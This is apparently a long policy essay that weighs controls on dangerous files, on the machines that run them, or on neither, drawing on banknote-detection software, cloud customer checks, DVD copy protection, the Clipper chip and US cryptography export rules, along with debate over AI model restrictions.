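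### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to all three controls is that copying a file takes almost no effort or money and nobody can undo it. Supporters accept this. Grewal's Pandora's box makes the same point, and the Belfer Center says that access to data is "often irreversible once released". Supporters conclude that the rule must be in place before the first release. Opponents reply that because one leak is enough to defeat the rule, it has to succeed every time and will eventually fail.

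One reply is that the most dangerous files never become public. Commercial secrecy does protect many leading models and much of the drug industry's data. This is a good argument for securing those files but a weaker one for the law, because their owners would keep most of them private anyway. Commercial secrecy also does not stop a gun designer or a university laboratory that wants to publish. Bloomfield and colleagues propose classifying laboratory data before anyone collects it, but there is no similar solution for the gun designer, who can work alone and tell nobody.

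The other reply is that even a rule that misses some copies makes a file harder to find, and casual users give up easily. That is plausible for guns. States Newsroom reported that Maryland police found a 3D printer and several firearms at the homes of two high-school students who had taken guns to school. Removing a file from search results might stop a teenager, but probably not a terrorist group.

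How much controlling a file helps depends on how much harm one person can do with it. Suppose 100 people would misuse a file, but 90 of them give up because it is hard to find. If the file is a pistol design, most of the harm disappears. If it helps someone build a virus that spreads from person to person, the ten who remain could still start a pandemic, and they are likely to be the most determined of the 100.

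## The case for making the machine check each file

People who want to control files have to act before anyone makes the first copy. Others would leave both machines and files in circulation and intervene when somebody tries to run a file. Whoever operates the machine would have to check what each job will produce and who requested it, and refuse the job if either looks wrong, though most users would never notice the check.

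Such a check can take two forms. In a provider check, the company that runs the machine examines customers' orders, as DNA suppliers do. In a device check, the manufacturer builds the check into a machine the customer owns, as New York may soon require for new 3D printers.

### Why device checks are harder to keep working

A provider keeps its checking software on its own computers, where customers can't study or remove it. The provider can add a newly discovered danger to its list overnight. If an order is ambiguous, the staff can ask the customer to explain it, and they can report suspicious orders to the police.

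The owner of a device can experiment on its checker in private. The owner may be able to remove it, which is Doctorow's objection. Even if nobody can remove it, the owner can keep altering a forbidden file until a version runs. Suppose the checker catches 99 out of 100 altered versions, and each new version is an independent attempt. If a provider runs the check and reports customers to the police after one refusal, a customer has about a 1% chance of success. Someone who tries 300 versions at home has a 95% chance that at least one will run, and can then publish it.

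Manufacturers also lose contact with their devices after selling them. Old machines stay in use without any check, and a built-in list goes out of date. One remedy is to make the device need a remote server's approval before each job, which is roughly what the White House's November 2026 policy requires of benchtop DNA synthesizers. This restores most of a provider's advantages if the owner can't bypass the server, but the server's operator may learn about everything the owner makes.

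### How printers came to refuse banknotes

The best-known device check protects banknotes. Since about 1996, many countries have put a pattern of small rings on their notes, and colour copiers that detect the pattern will not copy the note. No central bank has officially described it. The security researcher Markus Kuhn found it on the ten-euro note in early 2002, while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. He named it the EURion constellation because it looked like Orion.

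Home computers made it possible for anyone to scan a banknote, edit the image and print it. In May 2000 the heads of the main industrial countries' central banks authorised work on a response, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The result was the Counterfeit Deterrence System, software that stops computers and imaging equipment from capturing or reproducing a protected note. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed the system, had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36, according to CBCDG.

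Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) listed Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer software and Canon's scanner software among the products that contained it. Even the programmers of those products did not know how the code recognised a note. Murdoch thought the code came from the American company Digimarc. Central banks are still paying for upkeep more than twenty years later. Digimarc (2026) reported that they had cut their budget for the company's work by $1.8 million in 2025.

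Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains that Photoshop's version won't open a detailed image of a banknote. Adobe did not announce this at first. CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* reports that the company admitted it after a customer complained online about strange behaviour when opening a picture of a $20 bill. Kevin Connor, an Adobe manager, said that international bankers had asked Adobe to keep quiet. His email about it, headed "Cat's out of the bag...", reached Federal Reserve officials and appears in documents on EFF's website.

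The check placed a small burden on lawful users. The graphic designer Jason Sheldon had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but he told The Register that Photoshop still blocked the work (*Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users*, 2004). Two months later the central banks promised to supply approved images in countries where the software restricted copying.

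They also promised that the system could not track anyone's use of a computer. That protects privacy, but it also lets a counterfeiter whose printer blocks a job try again without attracting attention.

### Counterfeits before and after

Counterfeiters had already moved to ordinary office equipment by the time the software check arrived. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that digital printers produced less than 1% of fake US bills in 1995. The U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006) reports that 29 of the counterfeiting operations the US Secret Service shut down in 1995, or 18.9%, used digital equipment. By 2004, 453 of 469 did.

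The check did not reverse this. In fiscal year 2005, the Secret Service found digital equipment in 598 of the 611 counterfeiting operations it closed. Inkjet printers, laser printers and copiers produced $31.3 million of the $56.2 million in counterfeits passed in the United States that year, or 56%, according to figures in the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007). Eight years later, Nextgov reported, they still accounted for more than half of the $88 million in counterfeits that the government recovered.

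The total value of counterfeits passed in the United States also kept rising, from $43.4 million in 2004 to $102 million in 2023. But the supply of genuine money grew much faster, so counterfeits became a smaller share of the notes in circulation. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) puts that share at no more than about one note in 40,000, compared with an earlier estimate of one in 10,000 for 2005. Judson attributes the fall at least partly to notes that are harder to copy and a public that knows what to look for, and does not credit the software.

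Detected counterfeits in Canada fell from 552,700 notes in 2004 to 402,568 in 2005, soon after the software check spread. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* gave a similar explanation, attributing the drop mainly to more secure notes and police raids, and also mentioning stricter courts and more careful shopkeepers.

Canadian police figures separate counterfeits by printing method, though only from 2014. These are from the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*:

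| Year | Inkjet | Toner (laser printers and copiers) | Offset press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 44,128 | 32,008 | 201 |
| 2016 | 17,697 | 1,876 | 266 |
| 2020 | 13,635 | 1,290 | 7,775 |
| 2024 | 9,591 | 4,431 | 50,249 |
| 2025 | 67,678 | 3,293 | 121,438 |

Inkjet counterfeits fell by more than three-quarters over ten years, then rose sevenfold in one year. The figures include notes that police seized before anyone spent them, which made up almost four-fifths of the 2025 total, so a few large raids can change the totals substantially. Canada finished introducing plastic notes in 2013, which probably explains some of the early decline.

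It is hard to say how much counterfeiting the check prevented, because home printers became cheaper and better over the same period. There might have been far more fake notes without it. The figures do show that the check did not end counterfeiting on ordinary printers. The National Research Council said that such limits "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but are "not foolproof against a determined hacker". That is plausible, but the council did not measure the deterrence.

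A counterfeiter doesn't need to be much of a hacker, either. Nextgov describes a woman who soaked $5 bills in degreaser, scrubbed off the ink with a toothbrush, dried them with a hairdryer and reprinted them as $50 and $100 bills on a Hewlett-Packard printer. She admitted to making up to $20,000 this way over two years.

### Conditions that favoured the banknote check

Banknotes were an unusually easy case for a device check. At least four conditions helped, and they give a way to judge proposals for other machines:

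1. **The list of forbidden patterns is short and changes slowly.** Central banks decide what a banknote looks like, so they can print a mark on it for machines to find. Hardly any lawful job contains that mark by accident. A counterfeiter can't change the design much either, because the result has to look like a real note.
2. **A few manufacturers supply most users.** The central banks could reach a large part of the market through a handful of companies, without a law. Voluntary adoption may still have left gaps, since CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that some countries are considering legislation and import restrictions.
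3. **Most of the people it has to stop are casual offenders.** The National Research Council describes a typical "opportunist" as about 18 years old, working alone and making a few notes at a time on equipment bought for something else. Many such people will give up when the printer refuses. Professionals with printing presses never encounter the check, and foreign presses alone produced about 40% of the counterfeits, by value, passed in the United States in 2005.
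4. **Somebody else can catch what the check misses, and a miss does little damage.** Shop assistants and banks examine notes again, and Judson reports that a counterfeit rarely survives more than a couple of transactions. One that gets through usually costs its last holder $100 or less.

A device check can tolerate a weakness in one of these if the others are strong. For example, opportunists do get past the banknote check, but a cashier can still reject what they print. A check on files for making weapons would have much less backup, because nobody has to accept a weapon before its owner can use it.

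### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Cloud companies are well placed to check what their customers run, since they own the machines and a few large firms serve much of the market. But they have no short list of forbidden jobs to compare with a customer's files. American officials have therefore concentrated on who the customer is and how large the job is.

On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identities of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. Verifying owners matters because a banned organisation can easily rent computers through a new company. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the providers would also have to tell the government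 when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

Besides record-keeping, the proposal included "special measures" that would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or ban particular foreign customers, or whole countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials presented the rule mainly as a defence against foreign hackers who use American cloud services. WTTL's *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed* notes that other industries already check their customers in this way to prevent fraud and terrorism.

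The Commerce Department had not made the rule final when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training, though the identity checks came from an older order, from January 2021. BIS has since used export licences to address the problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau's November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Those data centres will therefore have to find out who owns their customers, even if the earlier rule is never made final.

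A cloud company can see the size of a job much more easily than its purpose. It knows who pays, which chips the customer has rented and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. From the chips and the rental time, it can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. For example, 10,000 H100s running at peak speed for 30 days can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the 2023 order's reporting threshold.

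The provider does not normally look at a customer's code, data or model weights, and customers with trade secrets or medical records have good reason to object if it does. Customers can also encrypt their work so that the provider can't read it. Power use and traffic between chips give some clues about the workload, but Shavit warned that running a climate model can look much like training an AI from outside.

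A company that runs its own AI model for customers can read each request and answer, so it can refuse to help with a cyberattack and close the account of someone who keeps asking. The cloud company that rents it the chips may see none of those conversations.

Neither kind of provider can see what a customer does elsewhere. A developer might split a training run among several clouds to keep each part below a reporting threshold, although this is inefficient because chips in different data centres exchange data slowly. Once the model is trained, splitting the work of running it is much easier, because each copy can run separately on a different provider's chips.

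## The case for controlling neither

Some critics would control neither the machine nor the file, and they object most to checks built into a machine that somebody else owns. Doctorow argued in 2011 that lawmakers keep proposing such checks because they apply to computers a rule of thumb that makes sense for cars. A car is a complicated product that is still a car without a hands-free phone, so lawmakers feel free to ban the phone. In Doctorow's view, a computer looks like the car but is really like a wheel. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but nobody asks for a wheel that is useless to robbers, because nobody could make one. Similarly, spreadsheets and games use the same basic operations, so a manufacturer can't stop one and leave the other by removing part of the computer.

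A manufacturer can only restrict a general-purpose computer by adding software that watches the owner and blocks some programs, and that software has to hide or resist removal. Doctorow calls the result "a computer with spyware". One of his examples is Sony, which put hidden software on six million audio CDs. The software installed itself on customers' computers, blocked attempts to read the music files, and altered the operating system so that owners could not see it running. Doctorow also expects that if owners remove the blocking software, its supporters will want a law against removing it, and then a law against telling other people how.

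His prediction that every such control ends in spyware is too sweeping. The banknote check in Photoshop began in secret, as he would expect, but after more than twenty years it shows no sign of having grown into general surveillance. One likely reason is that central banks can tolerate a counterfeiter getting past it. A government that could not tolerate a single failure would have much more reason to watch what owners do with their machines.

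In February 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier applied the argument to New York's plan for 3D printers that block gun printing. He sympathised with the aim but wrote that the solution "just won't work" (Schneier 2026, *3D Printer Surveillance*). He called it the same problem as digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop people from copying films and music. EFF adds that printing untraceable guns was already illegal in every state that proposed print blocking, and that people who break that law will hardly hesitate to bypass a checker.

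### How DVD copy protection failed

The critics' favourite precedent is the DVD, which went on sale in early 1997. A digital copy is as good as the original, so the film studios protected their discs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), which the electronics companies Matsushita and Toshiba had offered them the year before. Every disc held an encrypted film and the keys to unscramble it, which were also encrypted. A player used its own secret key to unlock the disc's main key, which unlocked a second key, which unlocked the film. The disc carried 409 versions of the main key, each locked with a different player key, so that players from many manufacturers could open it. If a player key leaked, the studios could leave the version it unlocked off new discs.

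By 2000, hundreds of manufacturers held licences to use the DVD encryption system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). They paid only an administrative fee of about $9,200, but they had to follow strict security rules and could not build a player with a digital output suitable for copying. The studios controlled the machines through these contracts. But anyone who bought a player and a disc had both the encrypted film and the key to decrypt it, so the system depended on no buyer finding the key.

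In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only by their online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed player to work out its keys and the scrambling method. They wrote a program called DeCSS, which Johansen posted on his website. An expert witness for the studios later downloaded DeCSS in seconds and used it to unscramble *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes.

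Cancelling the leaked key would not have helped for long. In November 1999 Frank Stevenson published an attack that let a home computer recover a disc's main key in under 18 seconds, which anyone could then use to work out every valid player key. Cancelling them all would have made new discs unplayable on every machine already sold. The keys were also only 40 bits long, at a time when American rules forbade the export of anything stronger. That gives about a trillion possible keys. Stevenson's attack needed about 2²⁵ steps instead of 2⁴⁰. Even without it, the same computer at the same speed could have tried every key in about a week.

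### What the law against circumvention achieved

Congress had already made it illegal to distribute tools for bypassing copy protection, through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002), the maximum criminal penalty for a repeat offence is $1 million or ten years in prison.

The studios sent legal threats to websites that offered DeCSS, and some removed it. In January 2000 the studios sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, and Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take the program down. Corley obeyed, but he urged readers to post their own copies and linked to sites that did. By July he had nearly 500 links. In August Kaplan rejected Corley's free-speech defence and banned the links as well.

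The program survived anyway. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, and the free video player VLC uses a successor to DeCSS that volunteers still maintain. They released a new version in July 2026.

The law worked much better against companies. In 2004 a federal court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular DVD-copying software, and in 2009 another stopped RealNetworks from selling a similar product. So copying software stayed out of the shops, though anyone willing to search could still copy DVDs for free. The studios could tolerate that, and DVD sales kept growing for several years after 1999.

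The restrictions also burdened lawful users. Johansen testified that he had wanted to watch DVDs on a computer running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. Judge Kaplan had some reason to doubt him, because DeCSS ran only on Windows. But he accepted that copy protection can also block lawful copying, and held that Congress had already decided how to balance the two.

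The law also led to attempts to suppress very small pieces of information. In 2007 the organisation that licensed the protection on the next generation of discs sent legal threats to websites that had printed one of its keys, a 16-byte number. Internet users responded by posting it far more widely. Doctorow had such episodes in mind when he complained that there were numbers people may not write down online.

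Kaplan drew a different lesson from DeCSS. A book pirate once needed a printing press, so a publisher could trace illegal copies to their source and shut it down. DeCSS spread more like a disease, because everyone who received the program could pass it on, and people who used it at home left little trace. Kaplan concluded that punishing only the people who copied films could not work, so the law had to stop the tool from spreading. But an order against one publisher of the program will not stop that kind of spread either. Kaplan admitted that this possibility troubled him, but he issued the order anyway, partly because refusing would have let people keep breaking the law simply because many others were doing so.

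The DVD case is strong evidence that a secret inside millions of private machines will not stay secret. It is weaker evidence against controls in general, because one successful attack on CSS was enough to give everyone perfect copies of a film. If someone defeats the checker on a 3D printer and publishes an altered gun file, anyone else who wants the gun still has to print it.

### Punishing acts and strengthening defences

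The critics would start with laws against harmful acts. Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* quotes a critic who points out that "we don't require lathes to phone home before turning metal", and that the law instead prosecutes people who make illegal things. Such laws can also cover someone who supplies instructions, as long as they take intent into account. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a law that covers only people who knowingly help with a crime.

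*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, extended this approach to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in it that whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A criminal who wants to steal an employee's password might ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email, and a marketing department makes the same requests. A model strict enough to refuse the criminal would be useless to the marketers, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the email arrives: spam filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff who can recognise a fraudulent email.

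They don't expect lawsuits to deal with the remaining risks, since it is often hard to prove what caused a harm, and the threat of liability can discourage useful work. They rely mainly on resilience, which means preparing for attacks so that they do less damage. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. When the first worms spread across the internet, governments did not restrict computers. Software companies paid people who reported flaws, issued repairs faster and tested their products automatically. Some of the testing tools found far more flaws than any human could, and anyone, including criminals, could download these tools. Defenders still gained more because they knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change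 was painful and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

Defenders may not need the strongest AI models either. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) describes Aisle, a security company that combines commercial models with open ones it has trained further and finds flaws at a fraction of the usual cost. These claims come from Aisle's founder, who has a product to sell. Schools, hospitals and small firms may also lack the staff to fix the flaws such a tool finds.

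For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict dangerous materials and equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is a check at the machine, so they do not oppose all such checks. They oppose controls on computers and AI models, which have many harmless uses, but accept controls closer to the weapon. Doctorow is more sceptical. In his 2011 talk, he mentioned machines that assemble biological material and conceded that some programs would "freak me out", but he thought banning instructions would fail.

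### When one act could kill very many people

This approach is weakest where a single attack could be catastrophic. Imprisoning the attacker doesn't help the people already killed, and the threat of prison won't deter someone who expects to die or doesn't expect to be caught. Defences can also take too long to develop. Western regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after scientists shared the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but about 1.5 million people had already died by then, according to official counts. An engineered virus released in several cities at once could leave even less time to respond.

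The journalist Derek Thompson made a similar objection about AI, arguing that its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary steps such as stopping companies from releasing a model. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the best private ones, so restrictions can gain only a few months. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) similarly interprets a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

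Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to gain more than a few months, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote access to private ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. They also warn that a country that relies on restrictions will be unprepared when a leak or a cheaper training method makes those restrictions ineffective. But an attacker building a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make those harder to get whether or not the attacker used AI.

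A head start of a few months can be valuable in computer security, because defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything as good. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so they see some merit in testing models before release. But a few months is not enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine. Their answer on biological weapons therefore depends heavily on physical controls such as DNA screening, which American policy still does not require for privately funded buyers.

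Kapoor and Narayanan's plan also needs a competent government. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money from better cyber defences. That may be true, but a government that gave up restrictions might not spend the money on defences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the American record on resilience "underwhelming". They think restrictions tempt politicians partly because a president acting alone can impose them on a few companies, while resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

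The deepest disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon exceed the limits they assume. If so, defences that take a decade to build would come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this unlikely, but they concede that encouraging the release of open models, as they recommend, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, though changing course would only stop further releases.

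## Can a file be kept from spreading? Cryptography export rules

For about fifty years the United States treated encryption as a weapon. Sending an encryption device or program abroad required a licence from the State Department, under the same laws that cover rocket launchers. By the 1980s encryption was becoming software that ran on ordinary computers. Nobody proposed to ration computers, so officials had to control the program.

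The rules date from the years after the Second World War, when governments bought nearly all encryption equipment. An exporter had to name the actual customer and wait weeks or months for an answer. Officials could refuse even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere.

Two inventions of the 1970s created a civilian market for cryptography. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 to protect its sensitive but unclassified data. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and online shopping later depended on it.

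The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried and failed to gain legal control over cryptography research. It hoped a committee would recommend restrictions, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily submit their papers for comment. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that officials then relied on export licences, which also gave them influence at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies built only what they could export. Diffie and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company of this kind, and opposed the controls.

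### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 a bill before the Senate urged makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read people's messages. Phil Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, wanted the public to have strong encryption before any such rule became binding. He wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypts email and files, and gave it away. Someone put it on the internet, and Reason's *Technology* (1994) reports that it soon reached London and Moscow.

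Customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993, and a federal grand jury investigated. Exporting such a program without a licence was a felony, but Zimmermann said that other people had put it online. It was also unclear whether posting a file on an American site counted as exporting it. In January 1996 the government announced, without giving a reason, that it would not prosecute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won’t Be Prosecuted*.

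By then Zimmermann's supporters had found a legal way to send the program abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department in 1994 about exporting a textbook that included the source code of several ciphers. Officials said he could export the book freely but would need a licence for a disk containing the same code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not try to ban the book's export, which Zimmermann wrote would be "politically difficult" when anyone could find the book in a library.

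In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and published a working copy. The job took more than 1,000 hours, but afterward anyone could download the program in minutes.

### Forty-bit products

Software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary products such as browsers and word processors. In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits, the same limit that left DVDs weakly protected. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could already get much stronger encryption for moving money.

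Each bit in a key is either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and someone who knows no shortcut will on average find the right one after trying half of them. Finding a 56-bit DES key takes about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long as finding a 40-bit key. Finding a 128-bit key takes about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as long as finding a 40-bit key.

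Researchers and hobbyists soon showed in public how little protection the shorter keys gave:

| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
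| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | A larger network of volunteers | About 40 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One machine that EFF built for less than $250,000 | 56 hours |

The first of these messages was an order form, filled in with an invented name and address and sent to the online shop of Netscape, the leading browser company. Damien Doligez, the French researcher who decoded it, pointed out that many people had access to as much computing power as he had used.

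The MIT computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every DES key. EFF's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds, but would have needed more than 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key.

Even so, the 40-bit limit was a real concession by the NSA. As Diffie and Landau explain, a listening station has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Encrypted messages stand out when only a few people use encryption, but when everyone uses it, even weakly, the station can't sort the messages and its storage fills up. The NSA therefore had reason to worry about how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was.

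### The Clipper chip

The government made one serious attempt to control the machine. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt phone calls with DES. The NSA feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps and hurriedly planned a chip that would let the police listen. AT&T agreed to use the chip and recalled the DES model, and the government promised to buy many of the new phones. The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. Nobody had to use it, but companies could export products that contained it.

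Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

1. Two phones agree on a fresh key for the call, and their chips encrypt the conversation with it. The key is 80 bits long, and the cipher is a secret NSA design.
2. Each chip also sends a 128-bit block. The block contains the chip's serial number (32 bits), the key for the call, locked with a permanent key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum, a short number that shows whether the block is valid (16 bits). The other chip refuses to decrypt the call until it receives a valid block.
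3. Police with legal authority record the call and read the serial number from the block. Two government agencies each hold half of that chip's permanent key. The police combine the halves, unlock the key for the call, and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way round the third step after the NSA gave him a sample of a related device. The receiving chip did not know the sender's permanent key, so it could test a block only by its 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until the chip accepted one, then send that block at the start of the call. The other phone would work normally, but the police would recover nothing. The method did not require opening the chip's tamper-resistant casing.

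Kehl and colleagues call this discovery the "final death blow". Jarvis and Martin disagree in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. They interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the dispute, including former officials, and most thought the main cause was the software industry's fear of losing foreign customers. Only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to be interviewed, and some may have wanted to defend their own record. But the government kept promoting similar schemes until 1997, which supports Jarvis and Martin's view.

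Blaze also thinks the chip would have failed even without his discovery. Software could already encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required a special chip. The growing store of keys would also have been an obvious target for thieves. AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the system, and its phones cost more than $1,000 each. The government was the only major customer, and most of the phones it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

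The plan had little public support either. The government asked for comments, and only two of the 320 it received were favourable. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code whose keys the government held. Only a ban on other encryption could have solved that problem, but the National Research Council advised in 1996 that no law should restrict the use of encryption inside the United States.

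The Clinton administration then proposed that private companies hold the keys. Any company that promised to develop such a system could export 56-bit products for two years. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to work on the idea, though probably not all of them meant to carry it out. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, joined but still attacked the policy in the *New York Times*. The European Commission rejected the plan in October 1997, which left American companies little hope of selling such products in Europe.

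### The rules give way

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge. The change did little at first, partly because the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too. On 31 December 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products to nearly all customers, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). Banks, health organisations and online merchants in 46 countries could also buy 128-bit products. But EFF had broken DES five months earlier, and most customers now wanted 128 bits.

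The White House gave up the limit on key length in September 1999, and new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell ordinary encryption products of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. The immediate reason was probably a bill in Congress that would have done much the same, sponsored by 258 members of the House, a majority. Diffie and Landau argue that by acting first the administration kept the power to change the rules again. The Bernstein ruling, and soon afterwards the Junger ruling, had also put the controls on source code in legal doubt.

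Commercial pressure had been growing for years. Online shops needed encryption that customers would trust. Volunteers around the world were writing more and more software, so officials had no single company to license. Even the armed forces wanted stronger commercial products, because building their own was too expensive.

The export rules that survive depend much more on the customer and the type of equipment than on the strength of the cipher. BIS still has encryption with keys longer than 56 bits on its control list, but phones, browsers and messaging apps can go to almost every country without an individual licence. Exports to heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea remain restricted. Equipment for large communications networks may need a licence if the buyer is a foreign government, and makers of some specialised products, including code-breaking tools, must submit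 them for review before export. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code openly have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard methods.

### How much delay the controls gained

Opponents of the controls often cited the number of foreign encryption products. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 abroad and 133 in the United States. By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 worldwide. A 1999 George Washington University study found that more than 500 foreign companies made or distributed encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and that their products were on average about as good as American ones.

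These surveys show that a determined buyer could find encryption, but they don't show that many people used it. When the National Research Council read the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products, it found basic mistakes. One British program accepted a one-character key. Another product's manual suggested that someone named Bill might choose "billbum". The council had no reason to think American security programs were better, but it saw an important difference between these separate programs and encryption built into software that people already used. A government study had found no general-purpose foreign software with built-in encryption.

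PGP had the same limitation. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of EFF, told Jarvis and Martin that it was "impossibly difficult to use". Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. He thought the agency would gladly have accepted a world in which no company earning more than $10 million a year wrote encryption software. By that standard, PGP's spread was a small loss, and the controls should be judged by what happened to mass-market products.

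Netscape's browser gives the clearest measure of how long export rules delayed sales of strong encryption abroad. By February 1996, American shops sold a version with 128-bit encryption, while foreign customers could get only 40 bits. Netscape could not sell the strong version freely abroad until January 2000, so ordinary foreign users waited nearly four years, though some banks and merchants got strong encryption sooner. Weak demand and slow engineering cannot explain the delay, because the product already existed.

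The delay is harder to estimate for other software. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide, but it noted that few Americans used encryption, although they could legally buy any kind. This was partly because most people didn't think about security. The export rules probably contributed too, as Froomkin argued in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996). Netscape's free download had only 40-bit encryption even for Americans, since foreigners could download it too, and Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with 40-bit encryption everywhere.

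Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concede that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. But for much of that time few civilians wanted encryption anyway. The 1990s were a much harder test, and the evidence from that decade suggests that the policy caused a delay of several years at most.

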